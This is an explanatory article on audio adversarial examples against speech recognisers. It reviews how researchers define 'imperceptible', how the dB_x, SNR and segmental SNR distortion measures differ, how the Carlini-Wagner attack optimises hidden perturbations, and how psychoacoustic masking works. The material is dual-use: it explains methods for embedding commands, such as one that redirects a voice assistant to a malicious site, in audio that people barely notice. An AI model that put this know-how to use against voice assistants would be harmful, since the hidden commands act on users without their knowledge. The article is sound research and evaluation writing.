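# Psychoacoustic masking and decibel measures of distortion in audio adversarial examples

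## What is an audio adversarial example, and what does "imperceptible" mean?

An audio adversarial example is a recording that someone has altered by adding a small signal, called the perturbation, so that a system that processes audio gives a wrong output. The system is usually an automatic speech recogniser (ASR), which turns speech into text, though researchers have also built examples against systems that sort spoken commands, identify speakers or analyse music. Attackers want the perturbation to change the output without people noticing, and much of the research concerns what "without people noticing" means and how to measure it.

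Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that they could make a neural speech recogniser return almost any sentence they chose. Their page of sound clips includes a pair of recordings that sound nearly the same. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, transcribes the original as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the altered copy as "okay google, browse to evil.com". They call the difference subtle and invite visitors to listen closely for it, which implies that an attentive listener can hear it. Another pair starts from four seconds of a Bach cello suite. DeepSpeech finds no speech in the original but transcribes the altered version as "speech can be embedded in music".

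### Recordings, perturbations and attackers

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. At 16 kHz, a common sampling rate for speech, each second of sound contains 16,000 samples, and each sample is a 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767. Samples stay near zero during silence and swing thousands of units in either direction during loud speech. If x is the original list and the perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, the adversarial example is their sample-by-sample sum, x + δ. An attacker can therefore adjust 64,000 numbers in a four-second clip.

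A targeted attack succeeds only if the recogniser returns a text that the attacker chose in advance, whereas an untargeted attack needs only a wrong output. Carlini and Wagner required the output to match the target letter for letter, and they achieved this every time on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten target sentences for each. They thought untargeted attacks were usually of little interest in speech recognition, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) took the same view in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

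That judgement now looks wrong. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, describe an untargeted attack on live speech. A language model predicts what the speaker will say next from the words so far, and a second network uses the prediction to generate a perturbation for the next three seconds. They measure the damage by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. At its strongest setting, the attack raises the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used recogniser, from about 2% to 35.6%. A transcript with that many errors is of little use, even though the attacker did not choose its wording.

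Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit recordings and see the output. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) tests both kinds of attack. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access, as do Qin and colleagues, which lets them use gradient descent. The attacker defines a loss, a number that is small when the recogniser's output matches the target text and large when it does not. The attacker then computes, for every sample in the recording, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the step, often thousands of times, while a penalty or limit keeps δ small.

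Carlini and Wagner feed the audio file directly to the recogniser, and their examples stop working when they are played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. A perturbation generally has to be larger to survive playback and re-recording, so a claim about how quiet an attack is should include how the sound reaches the recogniser.

### Decibels

The signals in question differ in size by factors of ten, a hundred or more, and engineers compare such quantities on a logarithmic scale. A decibel figure is the logarithm of a ratio, multiplied by 20 if the ratio is between amplitudes (such as sample values) and by 10 if it is between powers:

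$$\text{dB} = 20\log_{10}\frac{A_1}{A_2} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_1}{P_2}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the recording with the energy of the perturbation, appears in the literature in two forms. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, write it as 10·log10 of a ratio of powers. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses 20·log10 of a ratio of Euclidean norms, where the norm is the square root of the summed squares of the samples. The two forms give the same result for signals of equal length, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude and squaring a ratio doubles its logarithm.

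| Difference | Ratio of amplitudes | Ratio of powers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | about 2 | about 4 |
| 20 dB | 10 | 100 |
| 40 dB | 100 | 10,000 |

Relative peak distortion, or dB_x, compares the perturbation's peak with the recording's peak in decibels. A negative value means the perturbation's peak is lower. For example, if the recording peaks at 10,000 units and the perturbation peaks at 100, the distortion is −40 dB.

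Carlini and Wagner point out that "10 dB" means nothing unless one knows what the signal is being compared with. Two kinds of level are easy to confuse because both are given in decibels. Digital level measures the sample values in a file. Relative to a single unit, the largest 16-bit sample is about 90 dB. Sound pressure level measures sound in the air, relative to a standard pressure close to the faintest that people can hear. Vadillo and Santana class recordings below 50 dB as low in intensity and those above 70 dB as high. These are digital levels, corresponding to average sample sizes of about 316 and 3,160 units, but a reader could easily mistake them for sound levels in a room.

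The perturbation's level in the room depends on the playback equipment, especially the volume control, and the audio file doesn't record how a listener will set it. Turning up the volume raises the recording and the perturbation by the same number of decibels, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the perturbation gets louder in the room. Suppose speech reaches the listener at 60 dB of sound pressure and the perturbation is 40 dB lower, at 20 dB. The background noise of a quiet room, perhaps 30 dB, would probably mask it. If the listener turns the speech up to 80 dB, the perturbation rises to 40 dB, which is above the background noise.

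### Frames and frequency bins

Hearing depends heavily on frequency, but a recording's sample values give the signal's amplitude at each instant and do not directly show which frequencies it contains. The short-time Fourier transform cuts the recording into short overlapping stretches, called frames, and computes how much of each frame's sound lies at each of a set of evenly spaced frequencies, called bins.

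Qin and colleagues use frames of 2,048 samples that start 512 samples apart. At 16 kHz, each frame lasts 128 milliseconds and a new one begins every 32 milliseconds. The transform gives 1,025 bins, spaced 7.8 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz, and a steady whistle at 1,000 Hz produces a peak in bin 128. An analyst can transform the recording x and the perturbation δ separately, then compare their strengths in each frame and bin.

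### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Authors use the word for at least three claims about listeners, and each claim needs a listening test of its own.

Qin and colleagues call x + δ imperceptible if people cannot tell it apart from the original audio, x. The standard check is the ABX test, in which a person hears A, then B, then X, and says whether X is A or B. Someone who hears no difference can only guess, and will be right about half the time.

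A weaker claim is that a person who hears only x + δ notices nothing odd. Qin and colleagues consider this test the most representative of a real attack. That seems right, since a victim will rarely have a clean copy for comparison.

The most modest claim is that listeners can't make out the hidden words, even if they hear noise. The commands in *Hidden Voice Commands* were plainly audible but "unintelligible to human listeners". They were entirely synthetic, so there was no original to compare them with. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs and surveyed 204 people. For the versions designed to work through a loudspeaker, about 65% of answers reported something abnormal. Most people who heard noise attributed it to the speaker or to radio-like interference, and nobody identified any word of a command. Yuan and colleagues describe their songs as able to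 control a system "without being noticed", which is true of the command but not of the noise.

Indistinguishability in direct comparison is the strictest of these standards because, with the same listeners and playback, an example that meets it also meets the others. If people cannot tell x from x + δ when they hear both, they will judge x + δ alone just as they would judge x, and they will hear the same words in it. An example with a faint hiss may meet only the weaker standards, because listeners can take the hiss for the ordinary sound of a cheap microphone until they hear the clean version.

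In a listening study by Qin and colleagues, people had trouble detecting one set of adversarial examples when they heard a single clip, but did somewhat better when they could compare two. After hearing a single clip, 23% said that the altered recordings contained noise and 19% said so of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they heard both versions and had to pick the more natural one, they chose the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When asked whether two clips were identical, they said yes for 76% of the pairs with an altered clip and 85% of the pairs that were identical.

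In other studies, listeners understood altered speech correctly but still heard that something was wrong with it, so a comprehension test alone can make an attack seem much harder to notice than it is. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that 25 listeners rated 82% of the original clips as clean, but only 36% of the clips made with a model of human hearing, even when they heard those clips alone. The same listeners could still transcribe the speech correctly, and in the vast majority of cases they heard none of the words that the attacker had planted. Vadillo and Santana had 18 people listen to short spoken commands, which they named correctly about 94% of the time, with more mistakes on clean clips (nine) than on altered ones (four). In the ABX test, the same people picked out the perturbation 97% of the time in quiet recordings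 and 92% in medium ones.

In loud recordings the ABX score fell to 56%, close to chance. With only 36 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 72%, so listeners may still have heard the perturbation a good part of the time. The strict claim that there is no difference to hear is hard to support because a small test can miss a difference.

Some classifications and tests resemble these three claims but measure something else. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, ranks adversarial audio as noisy, clean or inaudible, in rising order of imperceptibility. Its "inaudible" category includes attacks that use frequencies outside the range of human hearing, but a file sampled at 16 kHz cannot hold ultrasound because it carries nothing above 8 kHz. In a test reported in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music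 Adversarial Attack* (2025), volunteers heard a piece of music and two altered versions, then chose the version closer to the original. This ranks the perturbations against each other but doesn't show whether people would have noticed either one. A perturbation that no person hears may also still be easy for software to detect. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) criticize research for confusing inaudibility to people with undetectability by software, because most of it assumes a defender who can only listen.

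### Limits borrowed from images

Researchers first studied adversarial examples in images, where they usually kept a perturbation invisible by capping the largest change to any one pixel, called the max-norm. Carlini and Wagner say they follow this convention for audio, basing their measure on the largest change to any one sample. They acknowledge that the measure may be imperfect, but say that a perturbation will be imperceptible if it is small enough. This is true of any measure of size, so what matters is whether the perturbations attackers need are small enough.

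Limiting how much each value can change often keeps a perturbation imperceptible in images. Qin and colleagues note that an attack on an image can succeed with changes too small to alter a pixel's stored 8-bit brightness. This works less well for audio, because a cap on each sample tends to spread a low, even noise through the whole recording, including the pauses, where there is little else to hear. On the clip page *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo and Santana give a perturbation that measures −48 dB by the usual comparison of peaks over the whole recording, but −25 dB by their own measure in the quiet background around the spoken word.

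The cap also doesn't limit how long the perturbation lasts. With a limit of 100 units on a four-second clip, one perturbation could reach 100 in a single sample and be zero everywhere else, which makes at most a faint click. Another could switch randomly between 100 and −100 for all 64,000 samples, which makes a steady hiss. Both have a max-norm of 100, but the hiss has 64,000 times the energy, a difference of 48 dB.

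A perturbation of a fixed number of units is larger relative to a quiet recording than to a loud one. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, gives 100 units as the maximum distortion in Carlini and Wagner's examples and describes 500 as "fairly perceptible". A perturbation of 500 units is at −26 dB relative to speech that peaks at 10,000 units, but at −6 dB, or half the speech's peak amplitude, in a quiet recording that peaks at 1,000.

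Xie and colleagues, who limit their own attack by SNR instead, observe that limits of this kind "correlate poorly with human audibility", and that a perturbation within the cap can be easy to hear while one that exceeds it can go unheard. A perturbation over the cap can go unheard because a loud sound masks weaker sounds close to it in frequency. The cap prevents an attacker from making full use of this masking.

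## How is the size of a perturbation expressed in decibels?

Carlini and Wagner measure the size of a perturbation relative to the original recording, using relative peak distortion, or dB_x. Later papers on speech recognition adopted this measure as a convention, though other authors prefer the signal-to-noise ratio. The two can differ by 10 dB or more for the same file, and neither accounts for what the ear can hear.

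### Comparing peaks

Carlini and Wagner take the level of a signal to be 20·log10 of its largest sample. They then subtract the level of the recording x from the level of the perturbation δ. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the quantities inside them, so the distortion depends only on the ratio of the two peaks:

$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i| - 20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i| = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

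Carlini and Wagner's printed formula takes the logarithm of each sample without first taking its absolute value. Audio samples are negative about as often as they are positive, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Someone who followed the formula literally and skipped the negative samples would find only the highest positive peak, so they would measure a perturbation that ran from −100 to +50 as 6 dB quieter than it is. Carlini and Wagner surely meant the absolute value, since they say they follow the image researchers' convention of measuring the largest change. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, and Vadillo and Santana also print the formula without absolute-value bars.

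For a recording that peaks at 10,000 units, the formula gives these values:

| Peak of δ | Share of the recording's peak | dB_x |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | −20 dB |
| 178 | 1.8% | −35 dB |
| 32 | 0.3% | −50 dB |

Researchers can use levels like these to assemble fixed-distortion sets, in which every example has the same stated distortion. Each 15 dB step in the table divides the amplitude by about 5.6. The smallest change a 16-bit file can store is one unit, which sets a lower limit on the distortion. One unit is −80 dB for this recording but −60 dB for one that peaks at 1,000. At −50 dB, an attacker can change each sample of the quieter recording only by a whole number from −3 to 3.

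For any one recording the denominator is constant, so dB_x is the max-norm on a logarithmic scale. Neekhara and colleagues built universal perturbations, each a single δ meant to make DeepSpeech mistranscribe almost any speech, and capped their peaks at 100, 200 and 400 units. Averaged over the test recordings, dB_x was −41.86, −35.84 and −29.82 dB, so it rose by 6.02 dB, or 20 log₁₀ 2, with each doubling. A perturbation that peaks at 100 units has a level of 40 dB, so the recordings must have had an average peak level of 81.86 dB, or about 12,400 units.

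Neekhara and colleagues allow perturbations of up to 400 units and describe them as "quasi-imperceptible". *WaveGuard* describes a perturbation of 500 units, only 1.9 dB larger, as fairly perceptible. The two descriptions need not conflict, since a sound becomes audible by degrees and listeners differ. But the decibel scale doesn't mark the point where a perturbation becomes inaudible, so people have to find it by listening.

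### How an attack lowers the distortion

Carlini and Wagner begin with the problem they would like to solve. If C is the recogniser and t the target text, they want the quietest perturbation that works:

$$\text{minimise } dB_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

The samples of x + δ must also stay within the 16-bit range. Gradient descent cannot handle this problem directly, because a transcript either matches the target or doesn't, and a near miss gives the optimiser no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the requirement of an exact match with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers already used to train recognisers. This loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the recogniser gives to all the ways of spreading the target's letters across the frames of the recording, so it falls as the target becomes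 more probable.

The peak causes trouble too. A maximum depends on one sample at a time, and as soon as the optimiser pushes that sample down, another becomes the largest. Carlini and Wagner report that the process often oscillates around a solution without settling. They deal with this by minimising the energy of the perturbation, to which every sample contributes, and using dB_x only as a limit:

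$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{such that} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared samples, ℓ is the loss, c sets the weight of the loss relative to the energy, and τ is the limit in decibels. The attack starts with a loose limit. When it finds a perturbation that produces the target text, it lowers τ and resumes from that perturbation, repeating until it can no longer find a solution.

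The resulting dB_x is the level at which one search stopped for one recording. A better search could reach a lower value with the same recording and text, so dB_x is an upper limit on the distortion the attack needs. The procedure uses neither listeners nor a model of hearing, so a perturbation in a pause counts the same as one under a loud vowel if their samples have the same size.

### Carlini and Wagner's results

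Carlini and Wagner published their distortion figures for Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech in 2018. Their main experiment gave a mean distortion of −31 dB over 1,000 pairs of recording and target text. The last column of the table below converts their means into amplitude units for a recording that peaks at 10,000.

| Task | Mean dB_x | Peak of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence | −31 dB | 282 |
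| The same, improved loss, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 126 |
| Speech to text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 1,259 |
| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 1,000 |

The mean distortion is −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. A perturbation at −15 dB has 32 times the amplitude of one at −45 dB and reaches 18% of the recording's peak. Some of the variation comes from the target text, since each extra character added about 0.1 dB to the distortion. Longer original recordings made the attack easier.

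The improved loss avoids further optimising characters that the recogniser already gets right. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser returns "ABCX", the CTC loss still falls when the attacker makes the "A" more like an "A". The replacement measures how far the target character's score is below the highest score of any other character in each frame, and is zero once the target scores highest. (The printed formula has the subtraction the wrong way round, but the explanation beside it is clear.) Carlini and Wagner also weight each character separately, because some are harder to produce than others. The method needs an alignment of characters to frames, which they take from a first attack with the CTC loss.

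The mean distortion fell by 7 dB, from −31 dB to −38 dB, but the improved attack had the easier task of fooling greedy decoding rather than beam search. Greedy decoding finds the likeliest alignment and reads the text off it, whereas beam search considers many alignments together. Under beam search, the improved examples often produced a transcription closer to the target phrase than to the original, but not an exact match. So −38 dB can't replace −31 dB as the mean distortion needed for an exact match on DeepSpeech in general.

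DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second, because it divides each second of audio into 50 frames and outputs one character per frame. Forcing it to produce text at that rate took the loudest perturbations in the study. Music also required loud perturbations, averaging −20 dB for five-second clips, and more computation. Making DeepSpeech return no text was far easier, and Carlini and Wagner could do it for any phrase with a distortion below −45 dB. They suggest that this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack, since an attacker can suppress unwanted sounds and keep useful ones.

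Adversarial examples needed about 10 dB more distortion to survive added random noise and about 15 dB more to survive MP3 compression. These increases would raise a −31 dB perturbation to roughly −21 dB and −16 dB, respectively.

Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room, and Neekhara and colleagues use the same comparison for −32 dB. This gives a fair idea of scale but doesn't establish that the perturbation is inaudible, since people can often hear the noise of a quiet room once the talking stops. The comparison is also inexact, because the decibel figures are ratios of two peaks, while the difference between talking and room noise is measured from sustained sound levels.

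Later results differ widely between recognisers. In *DistriBlock*, a study of how to detect adversarial audio, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) ran the Carlini and Wagner attack against seven systems for English, German, Italian and Mandarin. With 100 examples for each system, the average distortion ranged from about −31 dB for one Mandarin recogniser to about −54 dB for an English one. This spread shows that the attack doesn't always produce distortion near −31 dB. It doesn't measure attackers' progress since 2018, because the recordings and software differed from those used then.

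### Comparing energy

The signal-to-noise ratio uses every sample of both signals, where dB_x uses one sample of each:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Because it adds up energy over the whole file before dividing, a loud word can make up for a long stretch in which the perturbation is stronger than the recording. Segmental SNR reduces this effect. It divides the file into K short segments, computes an SNR in decibels for each, and averages the results:

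$$\text{SNR}_{\text{seg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{segment } k} x_i^2}{\sum_{i \in \text{segment } k} \delta_i^2}$$

Each segment counts equally, however quiet it is. A segment of digital silence would contribute minus infinity, so software often limits each segment's value. The limits and the segment length vary, and both affect the result.

dB_x, SNR and segmental SNR can differ widely for the same perturbation. Suppose the perturbation is a steady tone that peaks at 178 units and lasts for the whole clip, and the recording is another steady tone that peaks at 10,000. If the recording's tone also fills the clip, dB_x is −35 dB, and both SNR and segmental SNR are 35 dB. If it lasts for only a tenth of the clip, the peaks are the same and dB_x is still −35 dB, but the recording has a tenth of the energy, so SNR drops to 25 dB. If a faint background tone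 with a peak of 100 units fills the remaining time, the segments there have an SNR of −5 dB, because the perturbation is stronger than the background. Segmental SNR, the average over all segments, is then −1 dB.

| Recording | dB_x | SNR | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone for the whole clip | −35 dB | 35 dB | 35 dB |
| Tone for a tenth of the clip, faint background elsewhere | −35 dB | 25 dB | −1 dB |

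A listener could notice the perturbation during nine-tenths of the second clip, and only segmental SNR reflects this strongly. dB_x and SNR can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the perturbation is a single sample of 178 units in a one-second clip that the loud tone fills, dB_x remains −35 dB while SNR rises to 74 dB.

Speech widens the gap because its peaks stand well above its average level. If a recording's root-mean-square level is 15 dB below its peak, and a hiss stays at its cap of −35 dB throughout, the SNR is only 20 dB. An attack that minimises the perturbation's energy under a cap, as Carlini and Wagner's does, need not keep the perturbation at the cap all the time, so the actual SNR can be higher and can't be calculated from dB_x alone.

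Pizarro and colleagues report both dB_x and segmental SNR for real attacks, and the two measures sometimes disagree. They compare the Carlini and Wagner attack with one that uses a model of human hearing. By dB_x, which compares peaks, the hearing-based attack was louder against all seven recognisers, by between 0.7 and 16.7 dB, but by segmental SNR it was slightly quieter against five of them. Against the Italian recogniser, for example, it was 6 dB louder by dB_x and 0.4 dB quieter by segmental SNR. The contrast is larger for two untargeted attacks on the same recogniser, a genetic algorithm and projected gradient descent. The genetic algorithm's perturbations were 9 dB quieter by dB_x and 4 dB louder by segmental SNR, so an author could present either attack as the less noticeable one by choosing which measure to report.

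Energy measures have no established threshold of audibility either. *SirenAttack* (2019) attributes to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry a rule that imperceptible noise needs an SNR of at least 20 dB. For its own attack, it accepts examples below 20 dB on the ground that some noise is tolerable if it does not affect human perception. That standard suits an attacker who only needs people to understand the original words, but it doesn't support the claim that they hear no difference. Even a perturbation that meets the 20 dB rule can average a tenth of the recording's amplitude. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence that tries to force perturbations into the audible range, uses segmental SNR as a rough approximation of perceived quality and adds a listening test.

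### Signs and rival definitions

A quieter perturbation has a lower dB_x and a higher SNR. Pizarro and colleagues print dB_x as a positive number, so a larger value means a quieter perturbation. They give Carlini and Wagner's mean of −31 dB as 31 dB, and in their tables an attack at 18.36 dB is much noisier than one at 44.51 dB. Because they still call the quantity a distortion, a reader could mistake a larger value for a louder perturbation. A reader who finds a positive dB_x can check which convention a paper uses by looking for a known figure, such as the 31, or for an attack that the text describes as noisy.

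Some papers use decibels for a different comparison. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021), which shares its main title with Carlini and Wagner's paper, defines distortion as 10·log10 of a ratio of intensities. Intensity is a measure of power, so the result is more like an SNR than a ratio of peaks. The formula also compares the altered recording with the original, whereas Carlini and Wagner compare the perturbation with the original. As written, it would give a value close to zero for any small perturbation. If δ has a hundredth of the power of x and is unrelated to it, the altered recording has 1.01 times the original power, which is 0.04 dB. Yet the paper explains its negative values by saying that the distortion is quieter than the original signal, which would make sense if those values measured the perturbation.

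To compare two published figures, a reader needs to know which signals each ratio compares, whether it uses peaks or energy, and what part of the recording it covers. A difference in sign convention is easy to correct, but converting a peak ratio into an SNR requires the audio.

### Vadillo and Santana's criticism

Vadillo and Santana give the fullest criticism of dB_x in their preprint *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, which their page of sound clips accompanies. They read earlier work on speech as treating distortions below −32 dB as acceptable, then built perturbations that mostly met this standard and asked people to listen to the results.

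Their recordings came from the Speech Commands dataset, a set of one-second clips of single words such as "yes", "left" and "stop". For each class of recording they made universal perturbations, each intended to fool a small command classifier on any recording in that class. The most effective perturbation for each of the ten command words changed the classifier's answer on between 50% and 84% of recordings not used to make it, depending on the word. Average dB_x was between −40 and −48 dB for every class except "silence", and in each of those classes about 90% of clips or more were below −32 dB. The silence class averaged −30 dB because its recordings were quieter to begin with.

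Vadillo and Santana propose two changes to the measurement. They replace the peak with the average absolute size of the samples:

$$dB_{x,\text{mean}}(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i|\delta_i|}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i|x_i|}$$

where d is the number of samples. They also apply the measure separately to the spoken word and to what surrounds it. The vocal part is a continuous stretch that holds about 95% of the recording's energy, and everything before and after it counts as background.

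Suppose a recording peaks at 10,000 units, with an average size of 2,000 during the word and 100 around it. A perturbation that peaks at 178 and averages 40 throughout has a dB_x of −35 dB. The new measure gives −34 dB during the word but −8 dB in the background, where the perturbation is two-fifths as large as the recorded sound. The pattern was similar across Vadillo and Santana's clips. Nearly all the perturbations were well below −32 dB in the vocal part, but most were above that level in the background, where about half were above −20 dB.

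Visitors can hear the difference on Vadillo and Santana's clip page. It gives each clip's value under the usual measure and under the proposed one, which appears to be the average-based measure applied to the background. A companion page, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, has a second series of clips at the same dB_x levels.

| dB_x | Proposed measure, first page | Proposed measure, companion page |
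|---|---|---|
| −25 dB | −9 dB | −7 dB |
| −30 dB | −13 dB | −11 dB |
| −32 dB | −7 dB | −8 dB |
| −35 dB | −8 dB | −8 dB |
| −40 dB | −19 dB | −19 dB |

The two measures can also rank clips differently. On the first page, the perturbation at −32 dB should be quieter than the one at −25 dB, but it is 2 dB stronger relative to the background. No fixed adjustment to dB_x would correct this, because the gap between the measures varies from clip to clip. On the companion page, two more examples both measure −47 dB by peaks, but relative to the background one is at −25 dB and the other at −35 dB.

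For the listening study, Vadillo and Santana sorted recordings into low, medium and high loudness and assigned six of their 18 participants to each level. Every participant first heard 12 clips, some clean and some altered, named the command in each, and rated how natural the clip sounded from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a clearly artificial disturbance, while 4 meant that any noise probably came from an ordinary cause such as a cheap microphone. The participants then each did six ABX trials.

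Participants gave 65.5% of the clean clips a score of 4 or 5, compared with 33% of the altered ones. The difference was greatest in quiet recordings, where 86.9% of the altered clips and 14.7% of the clean ones scored 1 or 2. In loud recordings, the altered clips scored 4 or 5 slightly more often than the clean ones. The ABX scores and the participants' confidence followed the same pattern. Participants reported high confidence in over 75% of their answers for quiet and medium recordings, and low confidence in 75% of their answers for loud ones.

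These results are strong evidence against treating −32 dB as a safe level, but they don't show that the proposed measure is a good predictor of what people hear. Vadillo and Santana say on their page that it agrees better with human judgment, but their preprint reports the listening results by the loudness of the original and doesn't relate detection to either measure for individual clips. A perturbation of fixed size has a higher dB_x in a quiet recording, so people may have detected some of the quiet clips because those clips exceeded −32 dB. That is a less likely explanation for the medium recordings, where participants succeeded in 92% of trials. With six people at each level, one or two keen listeners could also have shifted the scores.

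Vadillo and Santana acknowledge that their way of dividing a clip suits single commands. The vocal part is a single continuous stretch, which captures the speech in a one-word clip. In a sentence, it would also include the gaps between words, mixing their quiet samples with the loud ones. For longer speech, an analyst would have to mark each pause or measure short segments, as segmental SNR does.

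Vadillo and Santana first tried perturbations tailored to individual recordings and found them "undoubtedly imperceptible", so they moved to universal ones, which need more distortion. Their listening results are therefore not a direct test of Carlini and Wagner's examples, which are each tailored to one recording. But producing a whole chosen sentence, as Carlini and Wagner's examples must, is a harder task, and many of these examples have a higher dB_x than the perturbations that Vadillo and Santana's listeners detected.

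Vadillo and Santana's early trials support Carlini and Wagner's claim that a small enough perturbation is imperceptible. But Carlini and Wagner never named −32 dB as the threshold, and they granted that their measure might be imperfect. The listening study suggests that no single value of dB_x could work for both quiet and loud recordings. The University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021) describes the version of the study that later appeared in *Computers & Security*, which had 36 participants and reached the same conclusion about the usual measures. In the article, Vadillo says that the problem remains open and that different kinds of audio will probably need different metrics.

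## How does one sound mask another, and how is the masking threshold calculated?

Masking occurs when a louder sound, the masker, keeps people from hearing another sound, the maskee. Because of masking, a perturbation that is obvious in a pause can be inaudible under a vowel. A masking threshold is an estimate of how strong an added sound can be, at each frequency and moment, before people hear it. Attackers borrowed the calculation from the designers of compressed audio formats such as MP3, who based it on decades of listening experiments.

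### Critical bands and the Bark scale

Masking depends on how the inner ear separates frequencies, which Painter and Spanias (2000) describe in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*. Sound entering the cochlea, a fluid-filled spiral, starts a wave along the basilar membrane, which runs the length of the spiral. The wave grows, peaks at a place that depends on the sound's frequency, and then dies away quickly. High frequencies peak near the entrance and low frequencies near the far end. Each place on the membrane responds to a range of neighbouring frequencies, so the cochlea works like a bank of overlapping filters.

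The width of such a filter is called the critical bandwidth, and researchers can measure it with listening tests. In one test, the experimenter widens a band of noise while keeping its overall level constant. Its loudness stays the same until the band is wider than one critical band, then begins to grow. In another, listeners try to hear a narrow band of noise between two tones. The noise stays equally hard to hear until the tones are more than a critical band apart, then quickly becomes easier to hear as they move further apart. Critical bands are about 100 Hz wide at frequencies up to 500 Hz, and about 20% of the centre frequency above that.

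On the Bark scale, one step equals one critical band. Qin and colleagues convert a frequency f in hertz to Barks with a standard approximation:

$$b(f) = 13\arctan\left(\frac{0.76f}{1000}\right) + 3.5\arctan\left[\left(\frac{f}{7500}\right)^2\right]$$

A 1,000 Hz tone is at 8.5 Bark, and 8,000 Hz, the upper limit of a recording sampled at 16 kHz, is at 21.3 Bark. Frequencies up to 4,000 Hz make up half of the recording's range in hertz but more than 17 of its 21.3 Bark.

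Painter and Spanias also describe an alternative scale, based on later measurements of the ear's filters, in which the filters continue to narrow below 500 Hz instead of staying about 100 Hz wide. The lowest harmonics of a voice are in this range, so the choice of scale can affect the calculated threshold for speech.

### The threshold in quiet

Even without a masker, a sound has to reach a certain level before anyone can hear it. This threshold in quiet varies with frequency. Moore, in *Psychoacoustics*, attributes it partly to the way the outer and middle ear transmit sound, since the cochlea itself is about equally sensitive to all but perhaps very low and very high frequencies. Audio engineers usually approximate the threshold, in decibels of sound pressure level, with a formula in which F is the frequency in kilohertz:

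$$A(F) = 3.64\,F^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6\,(F-3.3)^2} + 0.001\,F^4$$

The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies, the second lowers it around 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive, and the third raises it steeply at high frequencies.

| Frequency | Position on the Bark scale | Threshold in quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 1.0 | 23.0 dB |
| 500 Hz | 4.7 | 6.3 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 8.5 | 3.4 dB |
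| 3,300 Hz | 16.2 | −5.0 dB |
| 8,000 Hz | 21.3 | 4.8 dB |

A negative value means that a listener can hear a tone slightly weaker than the standard reference pressure. Painter and Spanias note that the curve represents a young listener with acute hearing and comes from tests with pure tones, whereas the noise from audio compression is usually a mixture of many frequencies. The same caution applies to a perturbation that sounds like a hiss.

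### Masking at the same moment

A masker raises the threshold most at its own frequency and within the surrounding critical band. The effect also spreads into other bands, further upward in frequency than downward. Much of this asymmetry comes from the way sound travels through the cochlea. The wave from a low tone passes through the places that respond to higher frequencies before it reaches its peak, then dies away soon after and hardly disturbs the places that respond to lower frequencies.

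Masking spreads further toward higher frequencies as the masker's level rises. Herre and Dick (2019) report in *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* that the slope of the threshold at frequencies above the masker depends on the masker's level and frequency, while the slope at frequencies below it hardly changes with level. Loud low-frequency sounds are therefore especially effective at masking higher ones.

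Noise also masks better than a pure tone. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias describe, a band of noise at 80 dB could hide a tone of up to 76 dB, a difference of 4 dB. In another, a tone at 80 dB hid a band of noise only if the noise was no louder than 56 dB, a difference of 24 dB. Studies of tones masking noise generally find differences between 21 and 28 dB. This is probably because a pure tone is steady, so a little added noise makes it waver audibly, whereas noise already fluctuates.

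### Masking before and after

A loud sound can also hide a weaker one that comes just before or after it. Forward masking, the effect on later sounds, lasts between 50 and 300 milliseconds, depending on the strength and duration of the masker. Jesteadt, Bacon and Lehman (1982) reviewed earlier measurements with tones and found that raising the masker by 1 dB usually added less forward masking than the 0.9 dB or so it typically adds when the two sounds coincide.

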